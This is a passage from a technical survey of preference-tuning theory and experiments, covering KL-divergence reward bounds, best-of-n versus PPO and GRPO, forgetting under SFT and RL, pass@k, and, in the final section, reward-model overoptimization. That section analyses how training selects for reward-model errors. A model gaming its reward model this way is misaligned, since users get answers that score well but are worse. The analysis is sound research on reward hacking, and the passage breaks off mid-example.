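Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, set out to explain why earlier experiments had found that reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. The proof takes a few lines. For any $t>0$, let $\pi_t$ be the exponential tilt with $\lambda=1/t$. The divergence of any policy $\pi$ from $\pi_t$ can't be negative, so

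$$0\le \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)=\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)-t\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{tr}].$$

Writing $\mu=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]$ for the base model's mean reward and rearranging gives

$$t\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mu\big)\le \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{t(r-\mu)}\big].$$

The last term depends on how often the base model produces unusually high rewards. A reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$ if that term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$ for every $t$, which roughly means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Dividing by $t$ then gives

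$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mu\le\frac{\text{KL}}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This holds for every $t$, so we can pick the one that makes the right-hand side smallest. That is $t=\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}/\sigma$, and the result is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]\le\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

The bound applies to every policy, so a better training algorithm can't exceed it. As Mroueh points out, the bound rises only if the base model's rewards have a wider spread or heavier tails. For one family with heavier tails, the bound gains an extra term proportional to the KL divergence itself.

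The bound holds for each prompt separately, so the relevant spread is the spread within a prompt. Averaged over prompts, the bound becomes the square root of twice the average $\sigma^2$ times the average divergence.

### The exact gain at the optimum

An upper bound leaves open whether any policy reaches it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues instead calculate what the tilt gains. The derivation of DPO expressed the reward through the optimal policy, here written $\pi_\lambda$:

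$$r(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\lambda\log Z(x).$$

Averaging both sides over the tilt's responses gives $\lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi_\lambda\,\|\,\pi_0)+\lambda\log Z(x)$. Averaging over the base model's responses gives $-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)+\lambda\log Z(x)$. Subtracting the second average from the first removes $Z(x)$ and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]=\lambda\,\big[\text{KL}(\pi_\lambda\,\|\,\pi_0)+\text{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)\big].$$

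The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. The formula holds for any distribution of rewards, but only for the tilt.

We can check the exact formula and the square-root bound using normally distributed rewards. As in the previous section's example, the tilt only shifts the mean reward, here by $\sigma^2/\lambda$. The KL divergence is $\sigma^2/(2\lambda^2)$ in each direction, so the exact formula gives $\lambda\cdot\sigma^2/\lambda^2=\sigma^2/\lambda$, which matches the shift. The square-root bound gives $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\cdot\sigma^2/(2\lambda^2)}$, which is also $\sigma^2/\lambda$. With $\sigma=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, both are 2.

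The formula from Monteiro Paes and colleagues shows that reward does not grow with the square root of the KL divergence for every reward distribution at every divergence. They write that it disproves the square-root scaling reported in earlier work, but this goes too far, because the formula contains $\lambda$, which changes along the frontier. For normal rewards $\lambda=\sigma/\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$, and substituting this into the formula gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$. The square root is also a good approximation for small changes under any reward distribution with finite tilts, because a weak tilt raises the expected reward by about $\text{Var}(r)/\lambda$ and the KL divergence by about $\text{Var}(r)/(2\lambda^2)$.

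The following invented cases show how much the shape of the reward distribution matters. In each, the base model's rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The exponential distribution has a long upper tail. The right-or-wrong reward is 2.5 for the 20% of responses that are correct and 0 for the rest.

| KL (nats) | Highest margin, normal | Highest margin, exponential | Highest margin, right or wrong |
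|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.15 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 5.94 | 2.00 |

At 0.1 nats the three rewards have gained similar amounts. At 4 nats the exponential reward has gained twice as much as the normal one, and its frontier is approaching a straight line. The right-or-wrong frontier ends at 1.61 nats, where every response is correct. The right-or-wrong reward's margin at 1 nat doesn't violate Mroueh's bound, because the sub-Gaussian parameter can be larger than the standard deviation. For a reward with a limited range, half the range is always a valid value for this parameter. Here that is 1.25, which gives a bound of 1.77.

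### Predicting the limit from the base model

The exact formula refers to the tilted model, which nobody has. The covariance identity removes the problem, since it expresses the gain through base-model responses alone. Monteiro Paes and colleagues draw $n$ responses to a prompt from the base model, score them as $r_1,\dots,r_n$ and estimate the gain as

$$\frac{\sum_i r_i\,e^{r_i/\lambda}}{\sum_i e^{r_i/\lambda}}-\frac1n\sum_i r_i.$$

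The estimated reward gain is the weighted average of the sampled rewards minus their plain average. The estimated KL divergence is the weighted average divided by $\lambda$, minus the log of the mean of $e^{r_i/\lambda}$. The same samples can be used for every $\lambda$, so varying $\lambda$ traces the whole frontier before any training.

Suppose four responses score 0, 0, 1 and 2. At $\lambda=1$, the best response has 61% of the weight, the estimated gain is 0.70 and the estimated divergence is 0.34 nats. At $\lambda=0.2$, the best response has 99% of the weight, the estimated gain is 1.24 and the estimated divergence is 1.35 nats, so both estimates depend almost entirely on one lucky sample. A strong tilt favors responses that the base model rarely writes, and a small sample contains few or none of them.

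The estimated divergence also can't exceed $\log n$, its value when a single sample has all the weight. This limit is 2.3 nats for 10 samples, 6.9 for 1,000 and 9.2 for 10,000. Monteiro Paes and colleagues saw the effect in their data. With 10 or 100 samples per prompt, the estimated frontier was too low and stopped too early, while the curves for 1,000 and 10,000 samples nearly overlapped over most of the range.

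### Best-of-n, PPO and GRPO against the limit

Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured how close three methods come to the frontier on two tasks. For summarization, the base model was Pythia-1B after SFT on the TL;DR summaries, and the reward model was another Pythia-1B. For safety, the base model was Zephyr-7B after SFT, and the prompts came from BeaverTails, a dataset of requests meant to elicit harmful answers. They trained the safety reward model themselves on pairs of responses with safety labels.

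They estimated the frontier from 10,000 responses per prompt, with $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 10, and ran best-of-n for $n$ up to 10,000. For PPO and GRPO, they trained 56 models in all with different settings. The highest margins within the range of KL divergence that the frontier covered were:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia-1B | Safety, Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 0.387 | 2.764 |
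| Best-of-n | 0.385 | 2.722 |
| Best GRPO run | 0.282 | 2.117 |
| Best PPO run | 0.214 | 2.084 |

These maxima don't compare the methods at equal divergence, so an RL run that stopped early would look worse than it should. But the full curves show the same pattern. At every divergence, best-of-n was on or near the frontier, and PPO and GRPO were well below it.

The near-tie in the first two rows is weaker evidence than it seems. On the safety task, the estimated frontier ends at 9.14 nats, just below the maximum of 9.21 for 10,000 samples. At that end, the estimator puts nearly all its weight on the best sample, which is also the response that best-of-10,000 returns, so the two results could hardly differ. The middle of the curve is a better test because the estimator uses many samples there.

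Normally distributed rewards provide an independent check because the true limit is known. The table uses the KL formula for best-of-n and a standard deviation of 1.

| $n$ | KL (nats) | Best-of-n margin | Limit | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 91% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 91% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 93% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 4.05 | 95% |

So best-of-n is close to the limit, though it falls 5% to 9% short under this distribution. Earlier theory also suggested this. Yang and colleagues had proved that best-of-n approaches the tilt as $n$ grows, but they assumed a simplified language model whose tokens don't depend on one another. Mroueh bounds the distance between the two policies at finite $n$, but the bound includes a factor that grows exponentially as $\lambda$ shrinks, so it is loose when the tilt is strong.

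### Why PPO and GRPO fell short

Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that current RL methods have a structural limitation. Their results are compatible with that, but there are other explanations.

The search over settings may have missed better ones, especially for PPO. Depending on the settings, PPO's best margin ranged from 0.92 to 2.08 on the safety task and from 0.01 to 0.21 on summaries. The two best PPO runs on summaries were so noisy that the main plot shows a third run, which reached 0.187. Because PPO's results are this sensitive to settings, a larger search could plausibly narrow the gap. On the safety task, all 13 GRPO runs had margins between 1.89 and 2.12, so more tuning of the same kind would probably not have brought GRPO to 2.76.

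Best-of-n also has information that an RL policy lacks, because it uses the reward model to score responses to the very prompt it is answering. An RL policy has to learn from the training prompts which responses score highly, then apply that to new prompts without the reward model. It must also fit the changes for all prompts into one set of weights, while the frontier treats each prompt separately. Some of the shortfall may come from having to generalize, and no change to the algorithm would remove that part entirely. Both base models are small, and a larger network might represent the tilt more accurately, but the experiments don't test this.

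Best-of-n requires extra computation for every answer. Its divergence is roughly $\log n-1$, so each additional nat multiplies the number of responses by about 2.7. Reaching 3.6 nats takes 100 responses and reaching 8.2 nats takes 10,000. PPO and GRPO require extra computation only during training, and then generate a single response. For a service with millions of users, a model at 75% of the limit would usually be the better choice. Beirami and colleagues find that choosing the best continuation block by block, instead of the best complete response, generally reaches a similar trade-off with about a tenth of the samples. Developers can also avoid the repeated sampling by fine-tuning a model to imitate best-of-n, although that model then has to generalize, as an RL policy does.

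If computation is the scarce resource, rewind-and-repeat is a better way to sample than best-of-n, though it gains less reward per nat. Beirami and colleagues compare the two. Rewind-and-repeat draws responses until one scores above a threshold, so it has the same distribution as the cutoff in the previous section. If a quarter of responses pass, it needs four draws on average, as many as best-of-4. For normal rewards, it gains 1.27 where best-of-4 gains 1.03, but it moves 1.39 nats from the base model instead of 0.64.

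### The verdict under win rate

Replacing the margin with the win rate changes the frontier. When the reward model is the judge, a response's chance of beating a newly sampled base response is its rank among base responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy with the highest win rate at a given divergence therefore tilts the base model by this rank rather than by the reward.

Best-of-n does even better by this measure. Best-of-4 wins 80.0% of comparisons, and the maximum possible at its divergence is 80.4%. For best-of-100, the gap from the maximum is negligible. A cutoff at the same divergence as best-of-4 wins only 73.5%. Beirami and colleagues report the same ordering in their small examples. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gets even closer to the optimal trade-off with Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of responses and returns the best. The paper's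 numerical comparison shows that Best-of-Poisson is practically equivalent to the tilt.

All of these comparisons treat the reward model's score, or the ranking it implies, as the goal, but a higher score can come with worse answers. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 512 responses to each of 1,319 school mathematics problems from three language models and used a general-purpose reward model to choose among them. As $n$ grew, the average score of the chosen response kept rising, while the share of correct answers rose and then fell. On a plot of score against divergence, best-of-n looks near-optimal at every $n$, even where increasing $n$ lowers the share of correct answers.

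Two theoretical papers analyze how good best-of-n can be when the reward model is imperfect, and they reach opposite conclusions. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a method by the expected true reward of its responses, and assumes that the reward model's score has a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ on the base model's responses. A small $n$ may miss the good responses, but a large $n$ finds more of the rare ones that the reward model overrates. Even with the best choice of $n$, the worst-case loss compared with a good policy grows as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the best possible method has a loss that grows as $\varepsilon$. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, and ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 could reduce best-of-n's expected true reward by 0.01, ten times the loss of the best possible method.

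Huang and colleagues achieve the better rate with a method that also samples from the base model but penalizes large probability ratios more heavily than a KL penalty does. Best-of-n achieves the same rate, up to a logarithmic factor, if the good policy doesn't make any response much more likely than the base model does. Huang and colleagues doubt that this condition usually holds.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use the win rate over the base model instead. They measure the reward model's error as the share of base-response pairs that it ranks in the wrong order, counting ties as partial errors. Under these definitions, best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is worst-case optimal, up to a logarithmic factor, among methods that sample from the base model.

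The verdicts differ because there is no limit on how much one response can affect expected reward. Suppose the base model gives a terrible response once in 10,000 tries, and the reward model mistakenly gives it the top score. Best-of-100 returns it about 1% of the time. This lowers the win rate by at most one percentage point, but if the response's true reward is 200 units below the usual level, it lowers expected reward by 2 units. The unfavorable cases in the proof by Huang and colleagues depend on rare responses with large effects like this. At $n=10{,}000$, best-of-n returns the terrible response 63% of the time and fails by both measures. When responses are scored only as right or wrong, each counts as at most one success, and the two analyses agree.

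Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is the more natural goal, since people supply comparisons and nobody observes a true numerical reward. Their argument is fair for most chat data but less persuasive when some mistakes are far worse than others.

Their guarantee also requires a very accurate reward model. Best-of-n makes no response more than $n$ times as likely, so best-of-20 can lose at most 2 percentage points of win rate if the reward model misorders 0.1% of pairs. But the ordinary reward models that Razin and colleagues tested misordered about 25% of held-out pairs. Some of those errors probably reflect noisy labels, but at a true error rate of 25% the guarantee would be meaningless by $n=4$. The theorem describes how the loss scales as reward models improve, and it can't guarantee best-of-n's performance with current ones.

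To handle large $n$, Sriraman and Block propose drawing many responses and returning a random one from a fixed top share, such as the best 5%. Drawing more responses then makes the cutoff more precise without making the selection more extreme. This policy is nearly the same as rewind-and-repeat, which is worse than best-of-n when change from the base model is measured by KL divergence. By worst-case win rate, the cutoff method matches a well-tuned best-of-n and doesn't deteriorate as $n$ grows. By the same measure, the method that Huang and colleagues proved optimal for expected reward can do arbitrarily worse than the cutoff method.

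## What differs between models with equal mean reward?

Models with the same mean reward can differ in how long their answers are, how far they have moved from the base model, which old abilities they have lost and which prompts they handle well. Few experiments compare models at an equal reward-model score. Most compare them at equal accuracy on a task, which is also a mean reward if a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

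### Equal reward-model scores

The most direct comparison comes from Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*. They fine-tuned Phi-3 Medium on demonstrations and then trained that SFT checkpoint in three ways: with DPO, with SimPO, and with LN-DPO, a version of DPO that divides the log-ratios by response length. The training pairs concerned safety and helpfulness, and the test prompts came from a different collection. A separate reward model scored the answers. After a search over settings, the best run of each method had these results:

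| Measure | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 1.6 | 0.3% higher | 2.7% higher |
| Mean length (tokens) | 119.8 | 100.8 | 92.4 |
| KL divergence from the SFT model | 55.0 | 40.7 | 43.6 |

The three models' mean rewards were within 0.05 of each other, and so were their margins over the SFT checkpoint they all started from. But SimPO's answers were 23% shorter than DPO's, and DPO had moved 11 to 14 nats further from the SFT model. In direct comparisons under the same reward model, SimPO beat DPO 51.1% of the time and lost 47.5% of the time.

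The best DPO and SimPO runs nearly tie partly because of the search. When Ahrabian and colleagues instead compared runs at the 75th percentile of each method, DPO beat SimPO only 44.3% of the time. A developer who can do only a few runs would probably not get equally good models from the two methods.

### Forgetting at equal accuracy

Training on one task often damages a model's performance on others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget when SFT and GRPO teach them a new task equally well. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls robots, to pick up a can in simulation. Both methods used the same prompts. GRPO rewarded only success and had no KL penalty.

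For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, so that they could compare how much of their old abilities GRPO and SFT models kept at the same accuracy on the new task. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, covering common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and coding, and tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers. As the GRPO models improved on the new task, their scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed. The SFT models lost old abilities, and those trained on mathematics did so even for small gains. On chemistry and tool use, the SFT models kept some of their old performance at moderate accuracy but lost it quickly at higher accuracy.

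To study the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task in which a small network takes an image of a handwritten digit and has to output any digit of the same parity. Many different models can be perfectly accurate on this task. Suppose that, for one image of an even digit, the base model answers "4" 70% of the time, "8" 10% of the time and an odd digit otherwise. A model that answers "4" 87.5% of the time and "8" 12.5% of the time is always right, as is a model that always answers "8", but their KL divergences from the base model are 0.22 and 2.30 nats respectively.

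Among distributions with equal mean reward, SFT learns whichever one the labels follow. RL reweights answers the model already gives, so it tends to end up near the base model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with 0-or-1 rewards and under idealized conditions, RL converges to the perfectly accurate policy with the smallest KL divergence from the base model.

They first trained the network on digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further on parity alone and measured how much worse it got at clothing. When they plotted this forgetting against the KL divergence on the parity task, SFT and RL runs fell on the same curve, and a quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96. Two arbitrary ways of labeling the digits gave different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but the same relation between divergence and forgetting. For the language models the fit was looser, with an R² of 0.71,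 which the researchers attribute to noise in their estimates.

These figures use a KL divergence averaged over the base model's responses. The usual version, averaged over the trained model's responses, did almost as well in the toy task (0.93). Measures of how much the weights had changed did much worse, at 0.34 to 0.58.

This correlation can't establish that the learned distribution matters more than the algorithm, so Shenfeld and colleagues changed the distribution and kept the algorithm the same. They calculated the labels that give perfect accuracy at the smallest possible divergence and trained a model on them with ordinary SFT. It forgot less than the model trained with RL. In another test, a model trained with SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model had the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as RL. SFT therefore doesn't have to forget more than RL, but it does when its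 training data move the model far from its starting point.

### Is KL divergence the cause?

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, but they question whether KL divergence explains the difference. They trained four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). For SFT they used correct answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on the other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests.

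The methods often scored differently on the target task, but a few pairs had similar scores. These results are for Qwen 2.5 7B, in percentage points. REINFORCE is an older, simpler RL algorithm than GRPO.

| Task | Method | Gain on the task | Average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | SFT | 9.4 | 14.6 |
| General knowledge | GRPO | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | SFT | 10.4 | 29.2 |
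| Arithmetic puzzles | REINFORCE | 11.9 | −0.1 |

Llama 3.1 8B shows the same contrast on general knowledge. SFT gained 11.1 points there, between REINFORCE's 8.6 and GRPO's 14.6, but it lost 38.5 points elsewhere, while the RL models lost none. SFT on arithmetic puzzles also reduced the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, from 41.6% to 0.0%, compared with 42.0% after GRPO. A reward margin computed only on arithmetic prompts would not reflect this drop.

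Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a simulation in which the model's distribution has two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. SFT penalizes the model for missing any part of the target data, so the model spreads out to cover the target and takes probability from the old hump. RL trains the model on its own samples, so it can move the new hump into place without disturbing the old one. When both methods had learned the new target equally well, overlap with the old hump, measured from 0 to 1, had fallen by 0.12 under SFT and hardly at all under RL.

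The simulation's results depend on its assumptions. When the model started with only one hump, RL caused slightly more forgetting than SFT (0.70 against 0.64), and even with two humps, RL began to cause forgetting when the new target was far away. It seems reasonable that a language model has more than one hump, but a sum of two bell curves is a very simple substitute for a language model.

Their measurements on real models are more informative. On two small models and three tasks, they compared GRPO with SFT on a larger model's answers and with SFT on the starting model's own correct answers. GRPO had the smallest KL divergence and the least forgetting in all six cases, but between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger divergence forgot more in only two of the six. For example, when Qwen 2.5 1.5B learned general knowledge from its own answers, its divergence was 3.0 and it lost 14.0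 points elsewhere. When it learned from the larger model's answers, its divergence was 9.2 and it lost 11.9 points.

Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52. That figure probably understates the correlation within a task, because divergences on different tasks have very different scales. For example, Llama 3.2 1B had a divergence of 1,255 after SFT on arithmetic puzzles and 61 after SFT on instruction following, but it lost similar amounts on other tasks (24 and 26 points).

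SFT on the model's own correct answers is the hardest case for the theory in *RL's Razor*. For each prompt, those answers follow the base model's distribution restricted to correct responses, which is the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the base model. The theory therefore predicts little forgetting, yet the Llama 1B model lost 34.6 points on other tasks after learning general knowledge this way. Presumably, training on a fixed set of samples moved the model well past the distribution they came from. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting but also left the model with a lower score on the task it was learning.

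Generating new answers from the current model at the start of each epoch mostly solved the problem. SFT on these answers matched or beat ordinary SFT on the target task, with little or no forgetting.

Despite their disagreements, both teams find that training on the current model's own responses protects old abilities, and that RL doesn't need a KL penalty for this. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that RL using only correct answers retained old abilities about as well as GRPO, so learning from mistakes doesn't explain the effect either. KL divergence on the new task seems to be a good warning sign of forgetting when one model learned from its own responses and the other from outside data. There is only weak evidence that it can rank two models that both learned from fixed data.

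### Weight updates

Two models with equal scores may also differ in how training changed their weights. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with several methods on the same solutions from a larger model. They froze the original weights and trained only small matrices added to the attention layers. They then compared the resulting changes by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

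Methods that reached about the same accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems could make very similar or quite different updates to the model. SFT on all the solutions, SFT on the correct solutions only, and RIFT, which weights each solution by its reward, all scored 87% to 88%, and the cosines between their updates were about 0.97. Discarding or reweighting wrong solutions hardly changed what the model learned. DFT, which multiplies each token's loss by the model's probability of that token, reached the same accuracy, but its update had a cosine of only 0.57 with SFT's.

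DPO and online GRPO, which samples new responses from the current model during training, moved in directions almost unrelated to SFT's, with cosines of about 0.06 and 0.03. They did not match SFT's accuracy, however. DPO scored 94.2% and online GRPO 93.7%, close to each other and to the untrained model's 94.0%. So DPO and online GRPO had margins of about zero over the instruction-tuned base model, and SFT had a negative margin of more than six points. (On a harder competition test the order was less clear, but that test had only 30 problems.)

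A low cosine is also weak evidence that two models behave differently. When Nikolich and colleagues repeated SFT with a different random seed, the cosine between the two runs' updates ranged from 0.07 to 0.36 depending on the learning rate. Averaging the two updates produced a model with almost the same loss, which suggests that the runs had reached the same solution in different coordinates. The close agreement among the three SFT-like methods is partly due to their shared seed. DPO also differed from them in using a learning rate ten times smaller and about a fortieth as many training examples.

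On the competition test, DPO's correct solutions had a median length of 5,100 characters, compared with 1,100 for SFT's. All nine of DPO's correct solutions included a step that checked the work, and none of SFT's three did. DPO may have kept the base model's way of writing solutions while SFT replaced it with the teacher's, but confirming this would require the same measurements on the base model.

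### Success spread over prompts

Two models can both have an accuracy of 50% when one solves half of the problems every time and never solves the rest, while the other solves every problem half of the time. If each gets eight tries at every problem, the first still solves 50% of them, but the second solves 99.6%. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries. For a given average accuracy, it is highest when the model is equally likely to succeed on every problem.

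In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) use "sharpening" to mean RL's tendency to make existing successes more reliable instead of adding new ones, and they show how to adjust it. They trained OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT and the pretrained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and tested them on the 2026 AIME competition. When they trained for success on a single try, the gain over the starting checkpoint shrank as the number of test tries grew. Training for success within two or four tries usually reduced the single-try gain slightly but improved results when the models had more tries. The pattern was similar on hard programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed. On those problems, the starting checkpoint caught up with the model trained for a single try when both had enough tries.

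The mathematics explains why. If a model solves a prompt with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. Raising $p$ slightly raises pass@k by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times as much. With four tries, this factor is 3.9 at $p=0.01$ but only 0.03 at $p=0.8$, so there is little to gain from making an easy problem more certain. Matrenok and colleagues prove that the best policy for pass@k under a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$ is still an exponential tilt of the base model, but with a different penalty for each prompt:

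$$\lambda_{\text{prompt}}=\frac{\lambda}{k(1-p)^{k-1}},$$

where $p$ is the trained model's probability of success. Easy prompts get a strong penalty and stay almost as they were.

For an invented set of three prompts and $\lambda=0.5$, the optimal policies have these success rates:

| | Base model | Trained for one try | Trained for four tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompt | 1% | 7% | 24% |
| Medium prompt | 10% | 45% | 40% |
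| Easy prompt | 80% | 97% | 81% |
| Mean | 30% | 50% | 48% |
| At least one success in four tries, mean | 46% | 72% | 85% |

The policy trained for one try has a margin of about 19 points over the base model, and the policy trained for four tries has a margin of about 18. The first gets much of its margin from succeeding almost every time on the easy prompt, while the second gets more of its margin from the hard prompt. A user who reads a single answer might slightly prefer the first policy, but a developer who can check many attempts automatically would clearly prefer the second.

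Pass@k doesn't measure how varied a model's successful answers are, so variety has to be measured separately. A model with one memorized solution to each problem can have the same pass@k as a model with ten, if both succeed equally often.

### Safety, conciseness and variety

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) measured variety along with factuality, safety and conciseness. They trained an SFT version of LLaMA-7B with several methods on a mixture of general and safety preferences. A much larger Llama model judged whether each answer was at least as good as a reference answer. The experiment didn't match the methods on reward, but DPO, PPO and ORPO (a DPO variant whose loss includes an SFT term) happened to reach nearly the same factuality on prompts like those in training.

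| Measure | DPO | PPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality, familiar prompts | 76.5% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| Factuality, harder instructions | 85.0% | 75.4% | 81.1% |
| Conciseness, familiar prompts | 43.1% | 62.1% | 61.9% |
| Harmful answers, familiar requests | 1.5% | 5.2% | 8.5% |
| Harmful answers, unfamiliar requests | 2.4% | 2.0% | 45.8% |
| Variety index, familiar prompts | 0.474 | 0.480 | 0.485 |

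The largest difference is in safety. ORPO answered harmfully more often than DPO, by 7 percentage points on harmful requests from the dataset used in training and by 43 points on those from a new dataset. People agreed with the judge on 98% of these safety decisions, so judging errors can't explain the 43-point gap. Comparing the three models only on factuality would not reveal this difference.

The conciseness figures are less reliable. People agreed with the judge on only 63% of conciseness decisions, and PPO has a much worse conciseness score in another table in the paper. DPO's low score is more believable, since the researchers also noticed that the DPO model tended to write long answers.

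Models can behave differently even when they share a reward model. Best-of-16 used the same reward model as PPO and had a similar factuality of 75.6%, but it gave harmful answers to 73.9% of the unfamiliar requests, compared with PPO's 2.0%. The SFT model it sampled from gave harmful answers to 91.3% of those requests. If all 16 samples are harmful, best-of-16 has to return a harmful one, whereas training can make refusals common. The reward model may also have preferred some harmful answers to refusals.

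To assess variety, the researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt and averaged three measures, based on similarity in meaning, whether one response implied another, and repeated wording. The resulting index was almost the same for the three methods and slightly above the SFT model's 0.469, so it showed no loss of variety from training. But averaging hid a drop in the measure based on meaning, which showed less variety than the SFT model for every trained method they tested except ORPO. How much variety a model loses at a given reward therefore depends on the measure, and none of these studies held reward fixed while measuring variety.

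### How often the scores are really equal

Some controlled comparisons find large differences in the mean reward itself. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with fine-tuning on filtered samples, using the same prompts and the same answer checker. The artificial problems applied several steps to a range of integers, such as keeping the multiples of 7 and then tripling them. For the filtered fine-tuning, Chaudhry sampled 192 answers per prompt from the pretrained Qwen3-4B and trained the model on the correct ones.

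On 73 prompts chosen because the base model solved them sometimes but not always, GRPO reached a test accuracy of 77.8% and the filtered method 66.9%, a gap of 10.9 points. With two other sets of prompts, the gaps were 8.4 and 9.2 points. Poor tuning of the filtered method probably doesn't explain the gaps, because Chaudhry tried nine configurations for it on each set of prompts and only one for GRPO. Sampling new answers from the improving model in three rounds closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap.

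The composition of the filtered data may explain part of the remaining difference. The method keeps every correct answer, so easy prompts contribute the most answers. In the set that mixed easy, medium and hard prompts, only 595 of 7,961 training answers came from hard prompts, and most of GRPO's gain on that set was on hard problems. Limiting the number of answers per prompt might have narrowed the gap, but Chaudhry didn't test this. Other studies found the filtered method close to GRPO when it resampled from the current model at every iteration.

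In the same experiment, the base model and the filtered model also had almost the same accuracy, 67.3% and 66.9%, when both always chose the most likely next token. With random sampling, the base model's accuracy dropped to 42.5%, while the models trained on filtered samples scored 51% to 54%. The margin from filtered fine-tuning was therefore about zero without random sampling and about 10 points with it. Much of the gain under random sampling could come from formatting, since a model rewarded only for stating a final answer, right or wrong, reached 60.3%.

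A tie may also disappear when the model gets larger. In Li's full comparison of about 240 training runs, SFT and DPO both scored 33.97% on GSM8K with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but SFT was ahead at 1.5 billion parameters and DPO at 7 billion. The gap between methods also depends on the test. At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 on MATH, a harder set of problems not used in training.

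SimPO's 9-point lead over SFT at 7 billion parameters came almost entirely from following the format the scoring program required. The format differences Li reports imply that the two models would score about 80.9% and 80.3% under a more flexible reading of the same outputs.

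## When does a higher margin stop meaning better answers?

A higher margin stops meaning better answers when the extra reward comes from the reward model's mistakes rather than from quality. The risk is greatest when evaluators compute the margin with the reward model used in training, because training has already favored responses that this reward model overrates. In overoptimization, the reward that training optimizes (the proxy reward) keeps rising while the reward that researchers treat as the standard of true quality (the gold reward) stalls or falls.

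### Why selecting for a score selects for its errors

Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality of a response plus an error, $r=q+e$. The covariance identity then splits the margin into two parts:

$$\text{Cov}_{\pi_0}(w,r)=\text{Cov}_{\pi_0}(w,q)+\text{Cov}_{\pi_0}(w,e),$$

where $w$ is the factor by which training multiplied a response's probability. Training raises $w$ where the score is high. A score can be high because the response is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training can't tell the two apart. So even if the errors average zero over the base model's responses, they average more than zero over the trained model's.

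Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected split when quality and error are independent and normally distributed. A response that scores $\Delta$ above the mean has an expected quality of

$$\Delta\cdot\frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(q)+\text{Var}(e)}$$

above the mean. If quality has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.5, two-thirds of any margin is real. Best-of-100 would have a margin of 3.07, made up of 2.05 units of quality and 1.02 units of error. The margin is inflated by half, but a higher margin still means better answers.

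The gold reward can fall only if the errors are larger for bad responses, or if the error distribution has extreme values. In an invented example, half of the base model's answers to a prompt are good (true quality 1), 49% are ordinary (0) and 1% are confidently wrong (−2). The reward model scores the good and ordinary answers correctly but gives the confidently wrong ones a 2. Training reaches the exponential tilt with KL penalty $\lambda$.

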